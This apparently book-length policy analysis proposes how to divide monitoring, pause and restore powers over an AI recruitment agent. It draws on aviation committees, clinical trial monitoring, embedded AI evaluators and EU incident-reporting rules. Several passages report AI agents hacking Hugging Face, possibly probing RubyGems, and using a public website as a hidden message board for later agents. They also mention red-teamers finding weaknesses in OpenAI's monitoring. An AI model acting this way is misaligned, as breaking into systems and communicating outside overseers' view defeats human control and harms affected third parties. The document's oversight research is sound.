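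Panels are too slow and take too much staff time to review individual alerts. If five members spent five minutes each on the 289 flagged rejections that the agent produces daily, they would use 120 working hours, compared with 24 if one person reviewed each rejection. Panels' time is better spent on appeals, patterns and rules.

A regulator can get involved without anyone's agreement. The others who could hold this authority depend on a contract, an employer's goodwill or a company's mandate, any of which can be withdrawn when a finding gets expensive. But a regulator that supervises thousands of companies can't approve each change to a threshold. It is better suited to stepping in when the others fail, using its statutory powers to demand records and order changes.

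### Event review committees in aviation

Since the 1990s, American airlines have shared the authority to review safety reports among groups with competing interests. In the Aviation Safety Action Program, pilots, mechanics and other staff report their own mistakes and the hazards they notice. A mechanic who reports fitting the wrong part can usually avoid punishment if he completes any required retraining.

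An event review committee reads each report and decides whether the programme covers it and what corrective action is needed. The committee normally consists of a manager from the airline, a representative of the employees' union and an inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airline. They can ask the report's author for more information, and they also recommend changes to procedures when others seem likely to repeat the mistake.

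The committee works by consensus. Under AC 120-66B, the FAA's 2002 circular on the programme, members can agree to a decision they don't think is the best possible one, as long as they can accept it. If they can't agree on an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decides. The programme does not protect reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

Each member has something the others need. The union can persuade staff to report, the airline can change its procedures, and the inspector can promise not to punish. The deadlock rule stops the airline or the union from blocking a decision indefinitely.

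The committees receive reports of mistakes that an airline would otherwise never have heard about, but it is much harder to tell how many accidents they prevented, because airlines join voluntarily and fatal crashes are rare. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general called the programme a missed opportunity in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). Unclear guidance had allowed inconsistent use and possible abuse, and the FAA had no adequate way of compiling and analysing the reports nationally. Each committee could handle its own cases while a pattern across airlines went unnoticed. The example of 400 employers and one misread diploma presents the same difficulty.

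The arrangement also depends on trust. The pilots' programmes at Delta in 2006 and American in 2008 lapsed after unions and management disputed how discipline should be handled. Both airlines later restarted them, but lost a source of safety information in the meantime.

Several differences limit the comparison with AI. The aviation programme exists because people will hide mistakes if they expect punishment, whereas an AI agent's actions are logged automatically. Protection from punishment would still be useful for recruiters, who might then admit that they approved rejections without reading them. Every member of an aviation committee also loses if an aircraft crashes, but the hospital loses very little when its agent rejects a good nurse, particularly if it has plenty of other applicants. Passengers have no seat on the aviation committee, but they can rely on its members' fear of a crash.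 Rejected applicants have no such assurance, so a recruitment panel needs somebody to represent them.

### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Clinical trials face a similar problem. A drug may be killing participants, but usually neither they nor their doctors know who is receiving it, and the company that developed it has a stake in the result. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, which reviews the results while the trial is running.

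The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) described the usual practice in its 2006 guidance, *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees*. A committee has at least three members, including doctors with relevant experience and at least one statistician. Some also have an ethicist or a patient representative. The sponsor, usually a drug company or a public research institute, appoints the members and generally pays them, but members should have no important financial interest in the trial's outcome.

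Committee members can see the results for each treatment group, but the sponsor's staff who run the trial should not see them. Meetings often have an open part, where the sponsor can discuss matters such as recruitment, and a closed part for comparing the groups. This deliberately gives the committee more information than the sponsor that pays for it, whereas most companies give outside AI evaluators less information than they have themselves.

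The committee agrees on its rules before it sees any results because, as in the sequential tests described earlier, repeated looks at the data would otherwise produce false alarms. Under one common rule, the committee recommends stopping early for benefit only if chance alone would produce such an extreme difference less than once in 1,000 trials. Members treat the rule as a guide because they also have to weigh side effects and outside evidence. They can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor makes the final decision.

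Committees have stopped serious harm this way. In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption and stopped two of the drugs early, in 1989. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs improved the measurement doctors were watching but increased deaths. An AI system's trust score could likewise improve while the system does more harm.

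An advisory committee's recommendation can also take effect quickly. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended ending the trial. Pfizer ended it the same day. The committee could not legally force Pfizer to stop, but a company that continued after such a warning would have had great difficulty defending itself in court.

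Confidentiality protects a trial but makes it harder to correct its sponsor in public. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told the company and the government institute involved that the figure might rest on outdated data. The public learned of the disagreement only because the institute chose to publish the concern. Three days after its first announcement, AstraZeneca lowered the figure to 76%.

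Stopping a trial early also distorts the evidence. Bassler and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 trials that had stopped early with 424 similar trials that had not. The relative risk in the stopped trials was on average 0.71 times that in the others. If a drug really cut the risk by 20%, a stopped trial would typically have shown a cut of about 43%, because committees tend to stop when chance has made the drug look especially good. An alarm on an AI system probably exaggerates the rise in harm in the same way, since it tends to go off after an unlucky run. Reviewers should therefore collect fresh data after a pause before deciding how bad the fault is.

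A clinical trial is also much easier to judge than a recruitment agent. The trial has a comparison group, an agreed outcome such as death, and a drug that stays the same. The agent has none of these, and its provider may replace the language model at short notice. The provider could create a rough comparison group by sending a random 2% of applications to recruiters who never see the match score, but this would cost money and would not show whether the recruiters were right.

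Monitoring committees also tend to meet every few months. In three months, the agent would take about nine million actions and wrongly reject about 9,000 people. A committee that meets this often could reasonably set the agent's rules and study patterns in its behavior, but someone else would need the power to stop the agent overnight.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given outsiders some access for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which says they gave METR more non-public information and editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. The new promises went further, and two months later Anthropic and OpenAI had kept them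 to quite different degrees.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with the outside evaluator METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less under the three tiers the company plans, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

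OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. The table lists the main terms at both companies.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
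| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; mostly pre-approved staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
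| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources available to OpenAI's assessors, depending on what each assessment needs. METR can choose its own priorities within the selected training run. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says its right to explain publicly what limited its work is particularly important.

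But this access falls well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

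Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessment teams. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its criticism draws largely on terms that the companies and evaluators had published. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of the September promise. He also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. His reading seems the fairest. The projects look worthwhile as research, but a company that chooses the topic, the team and the interviewees keeps much of the review authority.

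Most of the records these evaluators see come from training, testing and the companies' internal use of their models. Anthropic puts customer data off limits, and OpenAI says its first assessments focus on training and internal use. There are good privacy reasons for this, but as a result embedded evaluators do not yet review much of what deployed systems do to the public. If the recruitment agent runs on one of these companies' models, an evaluator there would probably never see that the model gave the nurse a score of 41.

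METR accepts no compensation for this work, according to its *Featured Research* page, though AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. It is less clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo Research, Transluce or Goodfire. Goodfire's work resembles consulting, and thezvi cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access, so even a nonprofit that takes no fee could hesitate to offend a company when only that company can grant it access again.

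None of the published terms described here lets an evaluator halt a training run or withdraw a model. Evaluators can only warn the company and, within limits, the public. A warning may be enough if investors, customers or courts react to it, as Pfizer presumably expected them to in 2006. But a data monitoring committee makes one clear recommendation, which the sponsor must accept or refuse. An evaluator's report may be a hundred pages long and let the company choose which parts to answer.

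Six people also can't read everything, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for an authority that can punish the bank. Small teams can still find important faults if they choose a narrow target. Two employees of safety organisations, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

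### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits all six companies to outside review. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary promises, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also describes it as voluntary. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

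According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. So each company can choose its evaluator, negotiate what that evaluator sees and help write the standard for judging the result. OpenAI has said its four embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, which suggests a company can satisfy the clause with short projects on topics it has agreed to.

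Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements, but her question is a good one. Partnership on AI's registers and disciplinary procedures would be one answer, but the accord establishes neither.

The board committee could prove more important than the auditor because directors can give orders to management. Under the accord, the committee is expected to receive reports from both the internal team and the outside evaluator and to make sure the company fixes any problems. OpenAI already had such a committee. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the company turned its safety committee into an independent board committee that can delay a model's release. None of the embedded evaluators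 has that power.

The committee's members still owe duties to the company, and they mainly see what management and evaluators bring them. It would be sensible to give evaluators the right to report to the committee directly, without clearing the text with management, and to require the committee to answer in writing within a set time. Even so, the accord would not help the nurse much, because it is not legally binding and covers a handful of large developers, not the provider of a recruitment agent.

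### Many may narrow, one may restore

One way to combine speed with independence is to let several parties restrict a system's permissions but allow only an independent one to restore them. The recruiters, the provider or an automatic rule could stop the agent's rejections within minutes, but none of them could restart the rejections just to clear a backlog.

The rule makes sense when wrongly continuing does more harm than wrongly stopping. A rejection held by mistake can still go out two days later, but a nurse who is wrongly rejected and takes another job won't come back. American drug regulation has a version of this rule. A sponsor can stop its own trial at any time, but it needs the FDA's permission to resume a trial the FDA has put on hold. The FDA must answer within 30 days of receiving the sponsor's complete response to its concerns.

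Letting several parties pause the agent independently risks needless shutdowns. Suppose four parties can each pause it, and each has a 2% chance of doing so by mistake in any month. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken pause is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8% a month. If all 400 employers could pause the agent for everybody, the chance would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁰⁰, which is over 99.9%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the most worried person decides, even if everyone means well and most correctly think the action is a mistake.

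Automatic rules can make this worse. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, software can change an agent's status without human approval, and an agent without valid status can't run. When one agent failed in their simulation of 17, the system also blocked the six that depended on it, while the other ten kept running. They also found that a simple but common method of setting the drift alarm triggered warnings for about 90% of the healthy agents in the highest risk tier. A warning alone doesn't shut an agent down in their system, but whoever sets the thresholds could still trigger or prevent many shutdowns. That is a good reason not to let the operating team alone decide how the thresholds are calculated.

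Shutdowns can also harm people. If the agent stops, recruiters take over, and they can be biased too. Hiring delays could leave a ward short of nurses. An independent reviewer may feel little pressure to prevent these harms, since newspapers are more likely to blame it for restoring an agent too early than for vacancies that stayed open a month too long.

Narrower pauses solve much of this problem. Recruiters would need 1,667 hours a day to read all 20,000 daily rejections across the 400 employers, or almost 17 hours for each of the 100 wrongful ones. Suppose instead that the pause covers only applications where the tool found no qualification for a job that requires one. If there are 600 of these a day and they include all the misread diplomas, reading them would take 50 hours a day, or half an hour for each wrongful rejection. The provider could keep up such a pause for weeks while it repairs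 the tool.

Three further rules seem sensible. Each employer should be able to pause only its own copy. Whoever narrows a permission should record the reason and the evidence, so others can see whether the same person keeps raising false alarms. The independent reviewer should have to decide within a fixed number of days, with a named substitute who takes over if the reviewer misses the deadline.

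The rule is also excessive for small, automatic changes. AWS's software lets an agent regain a tier after a window of good actions, without a person's approval. This is reasonable if the agent lost the tier because of a few retries. But a person should have to approve the restoration if the software detected an attack, a reviewer confirmed harm to someone, or the cause is still unknown.

### Dividing the powers for the recruitment agent

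For the recruitment agent, this suggests the following division:

| Power | Holder | Reason | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the formula and thresholds | The provider proposes, a joint panel approves a minimum, and each employer may be stricter | The provider knows the software, but the thresholds decide whose rejections go unread | The outside evaluator approves them alone, which is quicker but gives applicants no say |
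| See raw records | The outside evaluator, in a secure room, for all employers; each employer's risk function for its own cases | Only somebody who sees every employer can find rare faults | The regulator alone, on request, which protects privacy better but finds faults later |
| Narrow permissions | An employer for its own copy; the provider, the evaluator or an automatic rule for all copies | Speed matters most here, and a narrow pause is cheap | Two signatures for any pause that affects all 400, which means fewer mistakes and slower action |
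| Restore permissions | The employer's risk function after a local pause; the evaluator after a general one | Neither has to clear the backlog or sell the agent | The provider restores after five working days unless the evaluator objects, which shortens shutdowns but rewards an overloaded evaluator for staying silent |
| Hear appeals | A recruiter who has not seen the score rereads the application; the joint panel hears disputes | The first step is fast enough for an open vacancy, and the second brings in people outside the hospital | An ombudsman, who would be more consistent than a panel but might know less about the work |
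| Publish findings | The evaluator, with redactions only for personal data and trade secrets | Employers need to hear about faults even when the provider would rather they didn't | The regulator, which has less to fear from a lawsuit but would publish later |

The joint panel might have seven members, with two from employers, two from unions, two representing applicants, and one from the provider. It could decide by consensus, as the aviation committees do, and take a majority vote if it deadlocks. The FAA's tie-breaking power would be hard to copy, because a regulator is unlikely to send an official to the panel for every AI product. The regulator would still receive serious complaints and could overrule the whole arrangement where the law allows.

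Small employers without a risk function could ask the evaluator to restore their copies too. This would add to the evaluator's workload, so if pauses became frequent, it would be better for a group of employers to share a reviewer.

The evaluator's independence would depend considerably on its funding. If each of the 400 employers paid €500 a year into a common fund, the resulting €200,000 would cover perhaps two full-time staff. The panel could appoint the evaluator for a fixed three-year term, during which the provider could not dismiss it or cut its budget. The provider's reviewers would read the daily alerts, which would be too many for two people. The evaluator would study patterns, test the reviewers with seeded cases and decide on general restorations. If a product had only 20 customers, each would have to pay €10,000 a year to raise the same amount, and relying on employers' risk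 functions and the regulator might be the only affordable choice.

Under this division, the evaluator could notice the gap for foreign-trained applicants in the monthly figures, open twenty traces and stop automatic rejections where the tool found no qualification. The provider would repair the tool. The evaluator would then run the new version on 299 CVs with valid foreign nursing diplomas. If the tool made no mistakes, that would be enough to rule out a 1% error rate. Checking the results at five minutes per CV would take about 25 hours, so two people could finish within a five-day deadline.

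## Getting monitoring data to public authorities

A public authority has the legal power to intervene, but it starts with no data. It can get the nurse's trace in three ways: the provider reports an incident, the authority asks for records, or the provider sends data continuously.

| Route | What the authority learns | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | One event that the company considers serious, with the company's explanation | Low for the authority; the company must investigate and write | Harm that nobody noticed or that the company considers minor |
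| Access on request | Full detail on whatever the authority asks about | Moderate, since both sides need skilled staff | Anything the authority had no reason to ask about, and logs already deleted |
| Continuous feed | Changes over time and patterns across companies | High, since it needs a common format, secure storage and people to follow up alerts | Anything the feed has no field for |

EU law on AI relies mainly on incident reports and requests. Financial regulators have much more experience with feeds.

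### The monitoring plan

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for recruitment and the other uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. An agent already on sale by that date may stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly.

Article 72 matters before any incident, because a provider that doesn't monitor its product will rarely have anything to report. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. Deployers may supply this data, but the article doesn't oblige them to, so the provider should secure it by contract.

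The provider must base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the product's technical documentation. A good plan for the recruitment agent would include a monthly comparison of rejection rates by country of training, the name of the person who makes it, and the result that leads to an investigation. A weak plan might track only downtime and error messages, and would miss the diploma fault because it causes neither.

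The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans by February 2026. The amended article instead requires it to issue guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. If the Commission meets that date, providers of recruitment tools will have three months to adapt their plans.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Article 73 covers serious incidents. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* page also gives outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

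| Incident | Latest day for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the product or taking it off the market. It must also notify the Commission, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the bodies that enforce those rights, such as an equality authority.

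Much depends on what counts as serious, which the Commission was supposed to explain by 2 August 2025. It published a draft almost eight weeks late and took comments until 7 November 2025. In May 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) consultation page still had only the draft, so providers should treat its examples as provisional. The September 2027 deadline is for guidance on monitoring plans, not this document.

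The draft is fairly helpful on recruitment. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the draft's examples of reportable incidents include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. An AI output can also count if it leads to harm through a human decision, so a recruiter's approval wouldn't remove the provider's duty to report. But for fundamental rights, the draft covers only serious violations that affect many people.

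The diploma fault rejects people because they trained abroad, not because of their ethnicity, but many of them belong to ethnic minorities. EU equality law also prohibits this kind of indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it, and misreading a valid diploma seems hard to justify. A provider could still argue for weeks about whether the fault meets the definition.

### From the hospital to the authority

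Suppose the nurse complains in early 2028, when the duties apply, and all the affected employers are in one country. The case might go like this:

| Day | Event | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nurse complains, and a recruiter finds the diploma in her CV | None, because the draft excludes single cases |
| 2 | The hospital tells the provider, which opens a support ticket | None yet |
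| 20 | An analyst at the provider finds that the agent rejects foreign-trained applicants twice as often as others | The provider is arguably aware of a serious incident, so the 15 days begin |
| 24 | Twenty traces show that the extraction tool drops valid diplomas | The provider has established the cause and must report immediately |
| 35 | The 15 days end | Last possible day for the report |
| 42 | Seven days have passed since a report on day 35 | Last day for the authority to take measures |

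At 100 a day, the agent would wrongly reject another 2,200 people between day 20 and day 42 if nobody stopped it. The provider shouldn't wait for the authority, because Article 20 of the Act requires providers to correct a product as soon as they have reason to think it breaks the rules.

Day 20 is open to dispute. The provider could argue that the gap might have had an innocent explanation and that it became aware only on day 24, which would move the last reporting day to 39. The authority could answer that a competent provider would have checked other employers on day 2. Both arguments depend on who knew what and when, so the provider should keep the ticket and the analyst's first result.

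If the hospital itself recognises a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. Freshfields report that, under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within that time, the hospital takes over the provider's duties, even if its personnel department has never seen a trace.

During its investigation, the provider must also inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. The draft's examples include replacing the component involved and changing log files. The article doesn't require the authority's permission, so the provider could send a short first report on day 24, keep a working copy of version 1.8, and repair the tool the same afternoon.

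The deadline can be shorter when a fault affects several countries. The draft describes a widespread infringement as a breach that harms people's collective interests, has common features, and occurs in several member states at once. If the 400 employers were spread over several countries, the two-day limit could apply, and the provider would have to report to the authority in each country where the incident occurred. The same fault could therefore require a report within 15 days, within two days, or not at all, depending on where the employers are and how many of the cases anyone has linked to each other.

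### How 400 employers can produce no report

The fault wrongly rejects about 91 people a year at an average employer. If one in 50 of them complained, each employer would receive about two complaints a year and would probably correct each as an isolated mistake. The 400 employers together would receive about two a day, but if only one complaint in ten reached the provider, its support staff would open a ticket about once every five days. Unless somebody connected those tickets, neither the hospital nor the provider would be aware of a serious incident, and the 15 days would never start.

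Better statistics at the hospital wouldn't solve this quickly. If the fault doubles the rejections of foreign-trained applicants, an average employer would see about eight in 15 days instead of the expected four. But an agent without the fault would produce eight or more about 4% of the time, so around 15 of the 400 employers would see such a result in the same period anyway. The provider, with data from all the employers, would see 3,000 rejections instead of the expected 1,500, a difference that chance can't explain.

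Article 72 arguably requires the provider to add up the cases. But Reed and colleagues point out that regulation can discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that monitors thoroughly produces detailed evidence against itself, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim that it didn't know. One finding can also create legal problems under several laws. For example, bias that a bank discovers in monitoring required by its financial regulator might also reveal breaches of the AI Act and of data protection law.

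An authority could reduce this temptation by reading providers' monitoring plans before anything goes wrong and asking for the latest results of the comparisons the providers promised to make. A provider with no results would then have to explain why it hadn't made them.

### Which articles let an authority demand logs

Article 74 covers authorities' access to information about AI systems, but it doesn't mention runtime logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, providers must give authorities full access to documentation and to the data sets used to train, validate and test the system. An authority can also get the source code if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the rules, but only after it has exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. These materials wouldn't show what the system did in a particular incident.

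Article 21 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to give an authority access to a system's automatic logs if the authority makes a reasoned request, but only to the extent that the provider controls them. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate with authorities. Article 77 helps fundamental rights authorities obtain documentation, so an equality authority could learn how the provider had tested for discrimination.

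Financial regulation offers a useful model for organisations that don't control the data their suppliers hold. Reed and colleagues explain that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial firms to make sure their outsourcing suppliers cooperate with the regulator and give it access to relevant data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special contract terms to financial customers. The AI Act has no equally direct rule for the hospital, but the hospital's lawyers could copy these terms into its supplier contract.

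Authorities can also test a product without seeing any logs. EU product law lets them obtain samples under a false identity, and Article 74 lets them use this power remotely. An official could pose as a small clinic, subscribe to the recruitment agent, and submit 100 invented nursing applications that differ only in the country of the diploma. This would probably expose the fault within a day. It wouldn't show how many people the agent had already rejected, but it would give the authority good reason to demand the traces.

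These powers only help if somebody thinks to use them. The nurse's complaint could start an inquiry, but an authority that receives a single letter about a rejection may well file it with hundreds of others and not investigate. If the authority asks for her trace more than six months later, the provider may also have lawfully deleted it.

### Incidents involving frontier models

Large general-purpose models have separate reporting rules. These cover the company that develops the language model in the nurse example, if the model is powerful enough, but not the provider of the recruitment agent. They are also meant for incidents much more serious than a misread diploma.

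Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these as two days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm, all the same as in Article 73, plus five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Companies must then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

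Two American states have laws with similar aims:

| | EU | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, serious harm, serious cybersecurity breach, disruption of critical infrastructure | "Critical safety incident", such as loss of control or stolen model weights that cause death or injury | Critical safety incident, in terms close to California's |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
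| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Developers should also check Illinois's SB 315 separately and not assume that its triggers and deadlines match those of the other two states.

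California's threshold for reporting is high. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone would not normally count as a loss of control. The break-in could still be reportable if, outside a test designed to provoke deception, the model had deceived its own developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In the EU, the same break-in could fall under the five-day reporting limit for cybersecurity incidents.

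SB 53 also requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, which helps if a company hasn't noticed an incident or chooses not to report it. But incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have filed. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year from January 2027.

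### What OpenAI reported

The EU's system had its first real test in 2026. OpenAI notified the AI Office that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't formally report two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

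The other case involved a German website that programmers used as a shared notebook. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems turned it into a message board, where they stored results and left hints for later agents. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents.

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the website case. Asked about the case on 7 September, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, took this to mean a report on the website. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the website case. In the remarks quoted, the spokesman didn't specify which incident the report covered, so he may have meant the hack. Euractiv's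 account seems more likely to be right because it distinguishes between the three cases.

Outside researchers made both the website case and the RubyGems case public. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to trigger it. To make companies less defensive, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

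The code also uses a broader category, near misses, which doesn't appear in the Act. Hennis explains that companies must consider near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to revise their safety documents, but the reporting commitment doesn't cover them. The code also suggests watching public forums for unusual patterns of use, which might have revealed the message board. An authority could learn a lot by asking for a company's list of near misses, including how strictly the company interprets "serious".

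The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Article 91 lets the AI Office require documents in this way. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92.

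In October, the European Commission confirmed that it was investigating incidents caused by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the investigation the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. A request for information is a preliminary step, but it can lead to formal proceedings and fines.

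The companies may have a legal defence, because some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and agents in the Hugging Face case were part of a test. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm, but a court may not accept it. If the courts side with the companies, some of the most alarming incidents could fall outside the reporting duty.

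### The Financial Conduct Authority's data feed

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already receives data from financial firms every day. UK rules require investment firms to report their trades by the end of the next working day, in a fixed format that identifies the product, price, time and parties. This lets the regulator look for suspicious patterns without waiting for anyone to admit wrongdoing. For example, it can check whether somebody bought a company's shares just before a takeover announcement.

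The FCA now wants AI to do part of this work. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive said it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, where it collects a billion rows of data a day. According to the National Law Review (2026), the FCA's chief data officer said in a later speech that such an agent would supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions. The aim is to free human supervisors for harder cases. The FCA also plans to use AI tools to oversee the 60,000 legal and accounting firms that will come under its anti-money-laundering supervision in 2028.

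These are plans, and neither account gives a rate of false alarms or missed abuse. The FCA has shown that a regulator can collect a feed of this size, but not yet that an AI agent can supervise firms well.

Market data is also easier to use than AI telemetry, because a trade is a standard event and the transaction report contains much of the evidence of wrongdoing. The law has also defined insider dealing for decades. An official who reads "no nursing degree found" in AI telemetry can't tell whether it is true without the CV. If a bank's AI agent manipulated a share price, the FCA's feed would show the trades but not the instructions, tool calls or reasoning behind them.

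The volume of data is probably a smaller obstacle than investigating alerts. If each of the recruitment agent's actions produced ten log entries, the agent would generate a million rows a day, and 1,000 such products would match what the FCA receives. If each of those products raised one alert a day and each reviewer handled 60 cases a day, the work would require 17 reviewers, each of whom might need to understand recruitment, lending or medicine as well as software.

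Competition authorities also look for patterns that individual records may not reveal. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has a tool that scans public tenders for signs that bidders are secretly cooperating. Each bid can look normal on its own, just as each rejection can. The authority says its technology complements established legal and economic analysis rather than replacing it.

### The case for oversight during operation

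Reed and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that regulation of autonomous AI will have to move in this direction. They examined UK rules on online platforms, data protection and finance, as well as the EU AI Act, and found that regulators mostly assess conduct after the fact, using information and analysis that the regulated company provides.

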